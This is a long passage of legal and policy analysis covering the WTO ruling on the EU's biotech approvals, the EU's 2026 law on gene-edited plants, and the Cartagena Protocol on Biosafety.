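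The panel's approach is reasonable because the SPS Agreement defines an SPS measure by its purpose. It also spared the panel's three trade experts from having to judge the general safety of modified crops, which they were badly placed to do. Wüger explained before the final report came out that if the panel had found the freeze to be an SPS measure, it would have had to enter that debate by asking whether risk assessments justified treating all modified crops alike.

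The classification gives governments an odd incentive to delay decisions rather than ban products. A government that openly bans a product for health reasons must base the ban on a risk assessment, while one that leaves an application undecided has to justify only the delay. The incentive is limited, because the delay cannot lawfully continue and a refusal would probably be an SPS measure, which needs scientific support. The EU's own scientists had given favourable opinions on many of the stalled European applications, so refusing them would have been hard to defend.

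*Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* (Lim and Lim, 2006), written for the Third World Network, a group critical of modified crops, argued that the panel's provisional ruling faulted the EU only for failing to apply its own rules properly, and that a freeze on one product or on all of them might be lawful in some circumstances. The paper was right that the panel did not rule out every moratorium. But a government that declared one for health reasons would still have to satisfy Articles 2.2 and 5.1, or meet the conditions of Article 5.7.

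### Why the national bans failed

The panel treated the nine national bans as SPS measures because the governments had imposed them to guard against risks to health or the environment. Five countries had kept eight of the bans under the safeguard clause, and Italy had kept the ninth under the separate food law of 1997.

The scientific requirements applied in full to these bans. Everyone in the case agreed that the EU's scientific committees had carried out proper risk assessments of the products, with favourable results. The governments had submitted other studies, but the panel found that none was a risk assessment as the SPS Agreement defines it. The only qualifying assessments therefore supported approving the products that the governments had banned.

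The EU replied that a government may follow a minority scientific opinion, as the Appellate Body had accepted in the hormones case. The panel answered that the minority view had to be part of the risk assessment the government relied on. It noted that the EU had not identified any uncertainty in the existing assessments that would justify a ban.

The remaining dispute was over the meaning of "insufficient" in Article 5.7. The EU said that evidence could be enough for one government and too little for another, depending on how much protection each wanted and which risks concerned it. On this view, Austria could find the evidence insufficient even though the EU's committees had reached a conclusion. The panel asked only whether there was enough evidence to carry out a risk assessment. The committees had carried one out for each product, so the evidence was sufficient and Article 5.7 did not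 apply.

Oliva and Zarrilli argued that, under this reasoning, if one WTO member's assessment shows that the evidence is sufficient, other members might lose the right to take provisional measures, even if they have different crops, climates or wildlife. They also noted that the Appellate Body in the hormones case seemed to leave more room for differences between governments.

The Appellate Body later moved away from the panel's position. In October 2008, in the second round of the hormones dispute, it held that new findings can make evidence insufficient again even when an earlier risk assessment exists. Howse and Horn expected that decision to reduce the biotech ruling's importance as a precedent. They also thought the panel should have paid more attention to the weaknesses that had come to light in some of the EU's assessments, though they conceded that this would have been hard to do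 in this case.

The later approach might have helped a government with significant new evidence, but the European bans would probably have failed under it too, because the EU's scientists had found no such evidence to support them.

### Precaution and the Biosafety Protocol

The EU also asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of other international law. It relied mainly on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on trade in living modified organisms that allows importing countries to act when the science is uncertain. The Protocol normally gives a country 270 days to decide on an import, but the country can ask for more information and take longer. The EU cited these rules to argue that its delays were not undue.

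The EU had joined the Protocol, but none of the complainants had. Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified it. The United States had neither signed it nor ratified its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity.

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to take into account relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. Since several members had not joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the panel did not have to take it into account.

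The WTO panel gave three reasons for this reading. The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state bound by a treaty. Using only rules that bind all members helps keep their obligations consistent. And the panel found it hard to see why a sovereign state would agree to let treaties it had chosen not to join affect the meaning of one it had joined. The panel left open what it would have done if every member in the dispute, but not every WTO member, had joined the Protocol.

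The panel accepted that it could still consult outside treaties, as it might a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word. But it did not find it "necessary or appropriate" to rely on the provisions the EU had cited.

The EU argued that the precautionary principle had by now become a general rule of international law. The United States called precaution an "approach" that had no agreed wording and could not bind anyone. The panel noted that scholars disagreed and that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law. Like the Appellate Body in 1998, the panel declined to settle the question, and said it could decide the case without doing so.

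Oliva and Zarrilli found this last step weak. The panel had accepted that it would have to take the principle into account if it was a general principle of law, but then declined to decide whether it was. They also warned that if identical membership were required, environmental treaties would rarely influence WTO rulings. The Protocol had 135 parties by then, and several countries in sub-Saharan Africa had based strict national rules on it.

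Howse and Horn made a more technical case. They argued that "applicable in the relations between" need not mean "binding on every party", since the drafters could have used the Vienna Convention's usual words for binding force if they had meant that. The SPS Agreement itself directs members to base their measures on international standards, including some that not every member helped to write. Above all, the EU had asked the panel to use the Protocol only to help interpret WTO law, not to override it. They thought the panel should have explained more fully why it set aside a detailed treaty on the very products in dispute.

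The argument from consent is a strong reason not to bind the United States to the Protocol, but a weaker reason to give the Protocol no weight, because a treaty can help interpret a vague phrase such as "undue delay" without binding anyone. Even so, the EU would probably still have lost if the Protocol had been taken into account. The Protocol normally allows 270 days for a decision, with extra time for particular questions. That does not easily justify holding up all applications for years, and some had been waiting since 1996. Howse and Horn themselves accept that a correct reading of WTO law, taking the Protocol into account, might have led to the same result.

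### What followed the ruling

The European Commission decided not to appeal, although some governments and campaign groups urged it to. It had resumed approvals in 2004, so the finding against the freeze had little effect on it. The panel had made no recommendation about the freeze in a provisional version of its report, because the freeze seemed to be over. At the complainants' request, the panel used the final version to ask the EU to end the freeze "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Telos had pointed out earlier in 2006 that the findings on the national bans would help the Commission, which had been trying to remove the bans itself.

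The WTO adopted the ruling on 21 November 2006, but the governments did not give way. On 18 December, a large majority of EU member states voted to support Austria's right to ban two types of genetically modified maize. The next day, the EU told the WTO that it intended to comply with the ruling.

In 2008 the Commission made Austria allow imports of the two types for food and feed. But in March 2009 ministers again refused to lift Austria's ban on growing them. France banned planting MON810 maize in 2008, and Germany did the same in 2009. The 2015 opt-out then gave such bans a new legal basis.

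The opt-out may also be easier to defend at the WTO than the old bans. Howse and Horn report that the panel left room for measures with purposes outside the SPS Agreement, such as ethical ones, if they comply with other trade agreements, which do not require the same scientific basis. No WTO panel has tested the grounds the opt-out allows, such as town planning.

Canada and Argentina repeatedly extended the EU's deadline to comply and then settled, Canada in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. Both agreed to hold regular talks with the EU on biotechnology instead of litigating further. The settlements did not require the EU to approve particular crops or to end the national bans.

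The United States went further and asked for permission to retaliate on 17 January 2008, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the case record kept by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. The EU objected, and the matter went to arbitration. In February the two sides jointly asked the arbitrator to suspend work, under an agreement that lets the United States restart the process. It has never done so, and no arbitrator has decided how much retaliation it could impose. The United States therefore kept a right to resume its request, which is often wrongly described as an unused right to retaliate.

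The case is still on the WTO's agenda. In December 2010 the EU told other members that it had authorised 34 GMOs since the WTO set up the panel, according to a WTO news item (2010). The United States replied that the EU had approved none since August. More than 15 years later, American officials were still complaining about the pace of approvals. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), they said the Commission had authorised only two products that year, and asked it to approve every product that had passed its scientific assessment.

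The EU replies that the ruling never covered its approval system. That is true of the law itself but does not answer the complaint about delay. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), lists several genetically modified soybeans and maize types on which governments had again failed to reach a majority. The Commission had approved some of them by the end of June and was moving ahead with the rest.

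The ruling changed little in practice. The freeze had ended more than two years earlier, the approval law stayed in force, and the national bans outlasted the deadline for compliance. The complaint probably had more effect while it was pending, since it gave the Commission a reason to approve Bt11 in 2004. But the new labelling and traceability rules were already in force, so the Commission might have resumed approvals that year anyway. Since the ruling, the United States has used the case mainly to press for faster decisions on imports.

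The United States could retaliate more easily over beef hormones than over modified crops, partly because the EU's hormone ban shut out treated beef altogether and caused a clear loss. Modified soybeans and maize still reached European livestock in large quantities, and supermarkets would have refused most new modified foods even if the EU had approved them. The United States would therefore have struggled to show how much trade it had lost to the remaining delays, and retaliation would have endangered a feed trade that both sides wanted to keep.

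## Gene-edited plants: the 2018 court ruling and the 2026 law

The crops held up by the European freeze carried genes from other species. Gene-edited plants often do not, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they needed the same approval. In June 2026 the EU passed a law that exempts many of them starting in July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

### A definition older than the technique

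Breeders had used radiation and chemicals to mutate seeds for decades, so the 1990 directive's definition of a GMO would have covered many ordinary crops if an annex had not exempted mutagenesis. The 2001 directive kept the definition and the exemption. Its preamble stated that the law should not cover techniques that had conventionally been used in a number of applications and had a long safety record.

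Neither directive specified whether "mutagenesis" meant only the methods then in use. This hardly mattered until researchers could choose where to make a mutation. *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) dates CRISPR to 2012, eleven years after the second directive. A breeder can use CRISPR to change a single letter of a plant's DNA or delete a few. Radiation causes the same kinds of change, but in unpredictable places.

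### The ruling in Confédération paysanne

Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, objected to oilseed rape that breeders had made tolerant to weedkillers through mutagenesis. With eight other groups, it asked the French government to ban such varieties and end the national exemption for mutagenesis. When the government did not agree, the groups sued, and France's highest administrative court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

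On 25 July 2018, the Court ruled that mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so the resulting plants are GMOs and can be exempt from the law only through the annex. It interpreted the annex in light of the preamble, which limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record. The Court therefore excluded methods that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since 2001. It reasoned that altering DNA directly can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that the new methods produce new varieties much faster than random mutagenesis does. Their risks might therefore be similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and exempting them would go against the precautionary principle.

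After the ruling, a plant mutated with a chemical was still exempt, while a plant with the same mutation made by CRISPR needed full approval. This is a defensible reading of the directive, because the preamble refers to a safety record and edited plants had almost none in 2018. But Advocate General Michal Bobek, the Court's adviser on the case, had interpreted the exemption more broadly six months earlier. The result is harder to justify as policy, since the Court's reasoning did not depend on any evidence that a mutation is more dangerous when someone makes it on purpose.

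### Edits that no test can identify

A company that wants approval for a modified crop has to supply a method of detecting it, so that inspectors can find it in shipments. This is fairly simple for a crop with an inserted gene, because a test can look for the stretch of DNA where the foreign gene joins the plant's own DNA, which no other plant has. An edited plant may differ from its parent by only one letter of DNA. A laboratory that knows which letter to look for can find the change, but can't tell whether it came from CRISPR, a chemical or a chance mutation.

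The EU's network of GMO laboratories confirmed in 2023 that if two products have identical DNA sequences, no analytical method can show that editing produced one and conventional breeding the other. The preamble to the new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), includes this conclusion. The detection problem affects only some edits, but these include the small ones that breeders often want.

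The 2018 ruling therefore imposed duties that careful companies had to meet but inspectors could not reliably enforce against others. If an exporting country does not regulate edited soybeans, nobody there has to record the edit, so European inspectors do not know what to test for. Slovenia, however, argued in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) that the lack of inspection tools and the possibility of unintended genetic changes called for a thorough risk assessment. That position is coherent, but an assessment before sale does not help inspectors find plants whose developers never applied for approval.

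### From the ruling to the vote

Only the European Commission can propose EU laws, so in November 2019 the Council asked it for a study. In 2021 the Commission reported that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material from the same species or one that breeders can cross with it. EU law calls both "new genomic techniques", or NGTs.

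In July 2023 the Commission proposed dividing these plants into two categories. The GMO rules would no longer apply to category 1, plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. All other NGT plants would go into category 2 and still need authorisation.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024) records that Parliament accepted the two categories in 2024 but wanted labels on all the products. Parliament also wanted to ban patents on edited plants. The governments took until March 2025 to agree on a negotiating position. Four rounds of talks with Parliament followed, the last on 3 December 2025. Under the compromise described in the Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026), the governments accepted Parliament's demand to keep weedkiller-tolerant plants out of category 1, but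 refused labels for category 1 products throughout the food chain, and Parliament gave up its proposed patent ban in return for rules on transparency.

When the Council voted on 21 April 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia opposed the text. Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, which has the same effect as voting no. The other 18 governments represented roughly two thirds of the EU's population, just above the required 65%, so a single medium-sized country such as Greece or Sweden could have stopped the law by abstaining. The 18 included Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, the five governments that had set out to suspend approvals in 1999.

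Parliament voted on 17 June. At this stage of the procedure, an amendment needs the support of more than half of all 720 members, including those absent. Members from the Socialists, the Greens, the Left and one far-right group proposed amendments to restore labels or limit patents. One amendment, which would have added to what developers must submit, received 269 votes in favour and 357 against, with 39 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026), so it would also have failed under a simple majority. Some others failed very narrowly, according to an account by a French group critical of modified crops (Meunier, *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, 2026), so the high threshold may have mattered. Because no amendments passed, Parliament's president declared the Council's text approved (Council of the EU,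 *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026).

Nearly eight years had passed since the ruling, almost three of them spent on the legislation. Several things had made the change possible. Meunier points out that elections in 2024 had replaced many of the members who had asked for labels and a patent ban. The law also did not change the rules for crops with foreign genes, so politicians could support it without defending those crops. Silvia Sardone, speaking for the right-wing Patriots group, said its members still opposed GMOs but that NGTs were "entirely different". Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, had called for limits on patents. But it campaigned against the amendments because they could delay the law, the news agency Azertag reports.

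*Review 606*, from the opposing campaign group GMWatch, dates the industry's advance from the Brexit vote and the rise of the far right. The rise of the far right fits the vote in Parliament, although one far-right group opposed the law. Brexit explains the EU law less well, because Britain had voted for Bt11 maize in 2003 and 2004, so its departure probably removed a supporting vote from the Council.

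### Category 1

The law covers plants, including some algae, but not animals, fungi or microorganisms. A plant qualifies for category 1 if its edits stay within these limits:

- With targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. A deletion may be of any length.
- Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes. Changes in regulatory sequences, which control when a gene is active, do not count towards the three, and nor do changes in introns, the stretches inside a gene that the cell cuts out before making the protein.
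- With cisgenesis, a developer may insert or swap in continuous sequences of any length from the breeders' gene pool, meaning everything that conventional crossing could reach. A developer may also turn around or move the plant's own sequences. None of this may interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes. Soya has two sets, potato four and bread wheat six, so their limits are 40, 80 and 120.

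Herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticidal substance disqualifies a plant, regardless of the edit's size. The finished plant must also contain no foreign DNA that the developer inserted temporarily, such as the genes for the cutting enzyme.

A disease-resistant potato shows how this works. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists such potatoes among the edited crops already on sale or well advanced outside the EU. Potatoes have four copies of each gene, so a Dutch breeder who wanted to disable a gene that blight needs to infect the plant could delete ten letters from each copy. Those four deletions would be well below the limits of three per coding sequence and 80 in total, and disease resistance is not an excluded trait.

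Before a field trial, the breeder sends the Dutch authority a request with the DNA sequence data, a description of the technique and evidence linking the edit to the trait. The authority has 30 working days to check that the plant meets the criteria. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to raise reasoned objections. If nobody objects, the authority issues its decision within ten working days, about eleven weeks after the request. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the food safety agency EFSA and prepares a decision within 45 working days. A breeder that skips European field trials applies to EFSA instead, and the Commission decides.

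An authority must verify a company's claim that a plant belongs in category 1, although Meunier writes that the company need only declare it. The authority checks only whether the plant meets the criteria and does not assess risk. The procedure also removes the old source of deadlock, because national officials can advise the Commission on whether a plant qualifies but cannot block its decision.

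The Dutch potato and its conventionally bred offspring are then exempt from the GMO rules everywhere in the EU. The breeder must label seed potatoes "NGT-1" with an identification number, and the Commission lists the plant in a public database. The potatoes in the supermarket carry no label. Organic farmers may not plant the potato, though an accidental trace does not breach the organic rules. Austria cannot use the 2015 opt-out against the potato, but general food and seed law still allows emergency measures if it proves dangerous. If an edit significantly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the EU's separate law on novel foods requires a safety assessment.

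### Category 2

If a breeder changes one letter of oilseed rape's DNA so that it survives a weedkiller, the plant falls into category 2. The edit is smaller than the potato's, but weedkiller tolerance is an excluded trait. A plant without an excluded trait would also fall into category 2 if its developer inserted, say, 25 letters found nowhere in the gene pool.

The breeder of the oilseed rape needs a risk assessment, a detection method and normally a plan for monitoring the crop's effects on the environment. If no test can identify the edit, the breeder must justify that and meet adapted requirements. Developers of plants with useful traits, such as drought tolerance, can get EFSA's opinion in four months instead of the usual six, unless the plant tolerates weedkiller. The Commission and the national governments then decide under the GMO rules, under which governments have often failed to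 reach a majority. Products need a GMO label, and any country may ban cultivation. After its first renewal, the authorisation normally has no end date.

The law still depends partly on how a plant was made, although The Brussels Times describes it as regulating the plant's characteristics rather than the process. If another breeder produces the same oilseed rape with a chemical, EU law still exempts it from these rules, even though a laboratory may be unable to tell the two plants apart. The law's stated reason for treating weedkiller tolerance strictly is that careless use of the crops can breed resistant weeds and lead farmers to spray more, but its preamble states that this happens "regardless of the breeding technique".

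### The case for the law

The best argument for category 1 is consistency. If two plants could carry the same mutation and pose the same risk, it makes little sense to require years of assessment for only one of them. When the governments agreed on their position, plant scientists at EPSO (2025) argued that category 1 plants cannot be distinguished from plants bred by random mutagenesis. Chemical treatment can also leave hundreds or thousands of unplanned mutations in a plant, while the law allows category 1 plants at most 20 changes per set of chromosomes.

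Supporters also promise crops that need less pesticide and cope better with drought. Thirty European food and farming organisations endorsed the law on these grounds, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Jan Plagge, president of the organic movement's European body, calls the alleged benefits "pure speculation". He is right that nobody can yet measure them in Europe, where the old rules still apply, but the case for treating equivalent plants alike does not depend on those benefits.

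### Patents, labels and arbitrary limits

The dispute over patents has little to do with safety. Under traditional plant variety rights, a breeder may cross a competitor's variety with others and sell the result, but a patent on an edited trait can prevent that. Austria fears that small breeders will be driven out of the market. *NGT Vote* (2026), by the seed-diversity group ARCHE NOAH, argues that the law could give corporations control of genetic resources and counts roughly 2,000 patent applications worldwide on plants made with these techniques.

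The law responds to the patent objection mainly by requiring disclosure. Developers must list the patents they know of, and patent holders must declare whether they are willing to license them on fair terms. They may say no, and nobody checks the declarations. A voluntary code of conduct is due by January 2028. The Commission must study the effects of patents one year after the first products reach the market, and propose legislation "where appropriate". The preamble also cites the agreement on Europe's Unified Patent Court, which lets breeders use patented material to develop new varieties, but they still need a licence to sell a variety that contains the patented trait. The law therefore leaves the objection largely unanswered, although refusing category 1 status to safe plants would have addressed it only indirectly.

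Austria and Slovakia argued for labels on the grounds that shoppers have a right to know how breeders made their food. Supporters of the law can reply that the plants are equivalent to conventional ones. They can also reply that no test could expose a false label, but this argument is weaker because the EU already relies on written records to enforce labels on refined oil from modified crops. The new law already requires such information on seed, so legislators could have extended it along the food chain, at a cost. Instead, shoppers who want to avoid edited plants can buy organic food. Austria welcomed the ban on edited plants in organic farming but asked how farmers could comply without great expense when products such as animal feed carry no label.

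The same question has come up in England, which has its own law on edited plants. In June 2026 the High Court allowed a challenge to go ahead because the minister, acting on wrong legal advice, had decided against compulsory labels. He believed that his powers extended only to seeds (Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*).

Austria also called the numerical limits "not scientifically founded" (in German) and complained that negotiators had exempted introns and regulatory sequences from the limit of three without enough discussion. Hungary objected more fundamentally that the law counts molecular changes and ignores what the new traits do. A single edit could raise the level of a natural toxin, while 40 others might have no effect. This is a good argument against using the limits to measure danger, but their purpose is only to identify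 plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and conventional breeding can raise toxin levels too. Any exact cut-off is still partly arbitrary, since inserting 21 letters instead of 20 does not in itself make a plant less safe.

The Commission can revise the limits without a new law if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer match what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. Parliament or the Council can veto the change. This makes the limits much easier to update than the old exemption was. Changing the rules for the two excluded traits, or for edited animals and microorganisms, would require new legislation.

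According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old ones until then. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that two legal challenges to the law became public in September 2026, one from Slovakia at the Court of Justice and one from German organic breeders and others at the EU's General Court. Neither case automatically suspends the law, so developers can prepare for 2028, but the judges could still annul it.

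## The Cartagena Protocol on trade in modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a United Nations treaty that lets a country decide whether to accept a living modified organism (LMO) before the first shipment arrives. An LMO is a living organism with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. Seeds and whole grains count as living, but flour and oil do not. Governments disagree about whether a small gene edit makes a "new combination". Most countries have joined the Protocol since governments adopted it in January 2000, but several of the largest exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not.

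### Failure at Cartagena, agreement in Montreal

In November 1995, members of the parent treaty, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, agreed to negotiate a protocol on modified organisms. Developing countries had pushed for one against significant opposition from richer countries, according to *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental meetings. Negotiators met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. In August 1998, 13 of the draft's 40 articles were still entirely in brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

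That summer, at a meeting in Miami, six crop exporters formed a bloc called the Miami Group: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), a law article, calls this the most important strategic development in the talks. The group mainly wanted to exempt grain shipments from any requirement for advance consent, because soya, maize and oilseed rape made up most of its LMO exports. The United States could negotiate but not vote, since it had not joined the parent treaty, and Canada became the group's main spokesman.

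Most developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group. The Third World Network describes it as the UN's usual developing-country bloc without Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which had sided with the exporters. The group wanted the consent rule to cover grain as well as seed, and rules on who pays for damage. Like the EU, it also wanted a strong precautionary clause. Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland called themselves the Compromise Group, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe negotiated as a fifth bloc.

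The talks were supposed to end in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The chair of the working group asked delegates to adopt his own text, and many replied that they could not accept it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 February 1999* (1999). The meeting ended without a protocol because delegates disagreed about grain and trade law. Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that virtually every side was saying "no protocol is better than a bad protocol". But the failure suited exporters better than importers, because exporters could go on shipping, while a country that regulated modified crops strictly had no treaty to cite if another country challenged it at the WTO.

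Talks resumed in Montreal in January 2000 under Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister. He seated two spokespeople from each bloc at a round table and drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to set the speaking order. Delegates adopted the Protocol at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January. The last dispute was over the paperwork for grain. This surprised some of those present, who had expected it to be over precaution or trade law. Others told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that each side could later interpret the wording on precaution in its own way, whereas the cost of identifying grain would be immediate.

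The Miami Group got most of what it wanted on grain, which received a separate, lighter procedure. Negotiators also left most human medicines out of the Protocol, and exempted organisms in transit or meant for closed facilities from the consent rule. The EU and the Like-Minded Group got precaution into the articles on import decisions, although the Miami Group had wanted to confine it to the preamble, the objective and an annex. The Like-Minded Group also won a right for importers to weigh some social and economic effects, and promises of help for countries without regulators, but it got only a commitment to negotiate liability later. The EU conceded little, because its approval law already went further than the Protocol.

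### Seed needs consent

The Protocol's central mechanism, advance informed agreement, applies to organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seed. Suppose a company in Brazil wants to sell modified cotton seed in Kenya, where both countries are parties to the Protocol. Brazil must notify the Kenyan authority in writing or require the company to do so. The notification describes the modification, the technique, the resulting traits and the intended use, and includes any existing risk assessment.

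Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and 270 days from receiving it to decide. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information, and the time spent waiting for it doesn't count toward the 270 days. Or it can extend the deadline by a defined period. It must give reasons for anything except an unconditional approval.

Kenya must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the company to carry out and pay for. The assessors compare the modified cotton with ordinary cotton where farmers would grow it. They might ask how likely the new gene is to reach wild relatives and how much harm that would cause. After Kenya approves the seed, later shipments for the same use do not normally need a new procedure. Kenya can still reverse its decision if new scientific information appears. Brazil can ask for a review on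 the same basis, and Kenya must answer within 90 days.

If Kenya misses the deadline, the company still may not ship. The negotiators wanted to prevent an understaffed ministry from approving a crop by failing to reply. But the rule also lets an authority keep a crop out by doing nothing, as European governments were doing when the negotiators wrote it. A government that does this breaks its duty to decide, and if it belongs to the WTO it may also break the WTO's rule against undue delay, but neither breach gives the company permission to sell.

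### Grain moves unless the importer acts

A party that approves a modified crop for food, feed or processing must report the approval to the Biosafety Clearing-House within 15 days if the crop may be exported. This online database also holds national laws, import decisions and summaries of risk assessments. Importing countries are expected to watch the database and apply their own laws. A developing country that has no such law can declare in the database that it will decide on first imports within 270 days, based on a risk assessment. If it has no law and makes no declaration, the Protocol does not delay the shipment.

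The importing country must therefore approve seed before it enters, but grain can enter unless the country has acted to stop it. The difference matters most to poor countries, where farmers often plant some of the grain they buy or receive as aid, so grain imported as food can end up being used as seed.

Grain exporters must state in the shipping documents that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not intended for planting. Importers learn very little from this, since it is true of almost any bulk cargo from a country that grows modified crops. The Protocol gave parties two years from its entry into force to agree on more detailed requirements. In 2006 they decided that exporters who know a cargo contains LMOs, because their supply chain keeps modified grain separate, must say so. Other exporters can still write "may contain", so those who mix their grain have less to declare than those who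 keep it separate.

### Precaution and the preamble

Article 10.6 sets out the precautionary rule for seed, and Article 11.8 repeats it for grain. Insufficient scientific information about how much an organism might harm biodiversity does not prevent the importing country from making a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. The country may also consider risks to human health.

The Protocol's precautionary provision goes further than the Rio Declaration because it does not require the feared damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective. It is also looser than Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, which requires countries to seek better evidence and review the measure. Negotiators in Montreal agreed to delete a draft clause on reviewing precautionary decisions. Under the Protocol alone, a precautionary ban can therefore last until an exporter produces new information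 and asks for a review.

Most parties also belong to the WTO, so it matters whether the Protocol or WTO rules prevail if the two conflict. Most delegates rejected an article on this in an early draft because it would have made the Protocol subordinate to trade agreements. The final text replaces the article with three clauses in the preamble. The first calls for trade and environmental agreements to support each other. The second states that the Protocol does not change any party's rights and obligations under existing agreements, and the third states that the second is not meant to subordinate the Protocol to those agreements.

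Exporters can cite the second clause, and importers can cite the third. The US government told Americans that the Protocol in no way altered countries' WTO rights. Agence Europe's *European Commission very pleased about Montreal results* (2000) quoted Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, calling it "a breakthrough for international agreements on trade and the environment". The WTO panel on the European freeze set the Protocol aside, so it did not have to choose between these readings. No ruling has yet settled what the clauses mean between two countries that belong to both the Protocol and the WTO.

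### The exporters who stayed out

The Protocol took effect on 11 September 2003, after 50 ratifications. It had 173 parties by July 2020, including the EU, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. Brazil, China, India, Japan, Mexico and South Africa are also parties. Uruguay is the only member of the Miami Group to have joined. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified, and Australia and the United States did not sign. The United States would have to ratify the parent convention before it could join. Russia is not a party either.

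According to Oliva and Zarrilli, four countries outside the protocol, the United States, Argentina, Canada and Australia, grew 78.9 million of the world's 102 million hectares of modified crops in 2006, or about 77%. Joining the protocol did not prevent a country from growing them, since Brazil, already a party, had 11.5 million hectares.

Article 24 requires trade between parties and non-parties to be consistent with the Protocol's objective, but it binds only the party. If Kenya buys seed from an American company, the United States, which is not a party, has no duty to notify anyone. Kenya therefore has to use its own law to require notification from whoever brings in the seed. Companies comply because they want the sale.

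Canada's flax industry faced this commercial pressure in 2009, though the case involved EU law and not the Protocol. European laboratories found that Canadian shipments contained traces of Triffid, a modified flax that the EU had never approved and that Canada had withdrawn from sale years earlier. Europe was the main market for Canadian flax, so the industry began testing its seed and cargoes, although Canada had accepted no international obligation to do so.

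An importer with less bargaining power may have to accept the exporters' terms. In October 2003 Mexico, a party to the Protocol, signed an arrangement on grain documents with Canada and the United States. It exempted a cargo from the "may contain" statement if buyer and seller had agreed to treat the cargo as unmodified and at least 95% of it was unmodified. The Protocol allows such arrangements if they do not lower protection, but it is hard to see how a 5% allowance met that condition when the EU was requiring labels above 0.9%. Non-party exporters have followed importers' rules where the importer had a clear law, laboratories to test cargoes and a market worth keeping. The Protocol supplied none of these, although it gave governments a reason to write the law.

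### What happens to a party that does nothing

Parties have to report regularly on how they carry out the Protocol, but nobody inspects them. In 2004 the parties set up a 15-member Compliance Committee, which reviews problems and can take up a case if a government reports its own difficulties or if another government complains of being affected. The committee mostly offers advice and helps governments draw up plans to comply. The meeting of the parties can go further by arranging assistance, issuing a formal caution or publishing the case. It cannot fine a country or authorise trade sanctions, and in 2004 the parties put off deciding what to do about repeated breaches.

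A party that never passes a biosafety law can therefore expect letters, offers of training and perhaps a caution. This approach makes some sense because most governments that fall behind lack money and specialists, and a penalty would provide neither. But it is no use against a government that prefers not to comply. The parent convention allows disputes to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only if both governments have accepted this in advance. Otherwise, a government can demand only conciliation, whose outcome is not binding.

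After ten years, parties adopted the promised liability rules in October 2010 as the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol. It came into force in March 2018 for the minority of countries that had ratified it. It covers measurable and significant damage to biodiversity. If a modified plant spread from a trial plot and displaced a wild species, the national authority would identify the operator, whoever controlled the plant, and require them to contain the damage and restore what they could. The authority could also do the work itself and recover the cost from the operator.

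Many developing countries had wanted an international rule making exporters pay compensation. The supplement instead leaves claims by injured farmers or landowners to each country's courts and law, and lets countries cap what an operator owes. It goes further than the main treaty in requiring national laws to cover damage from organisms that came from non-parties. But an authority can collect only from an operator it can find, so a local importer is a more likely target than an American seed company.

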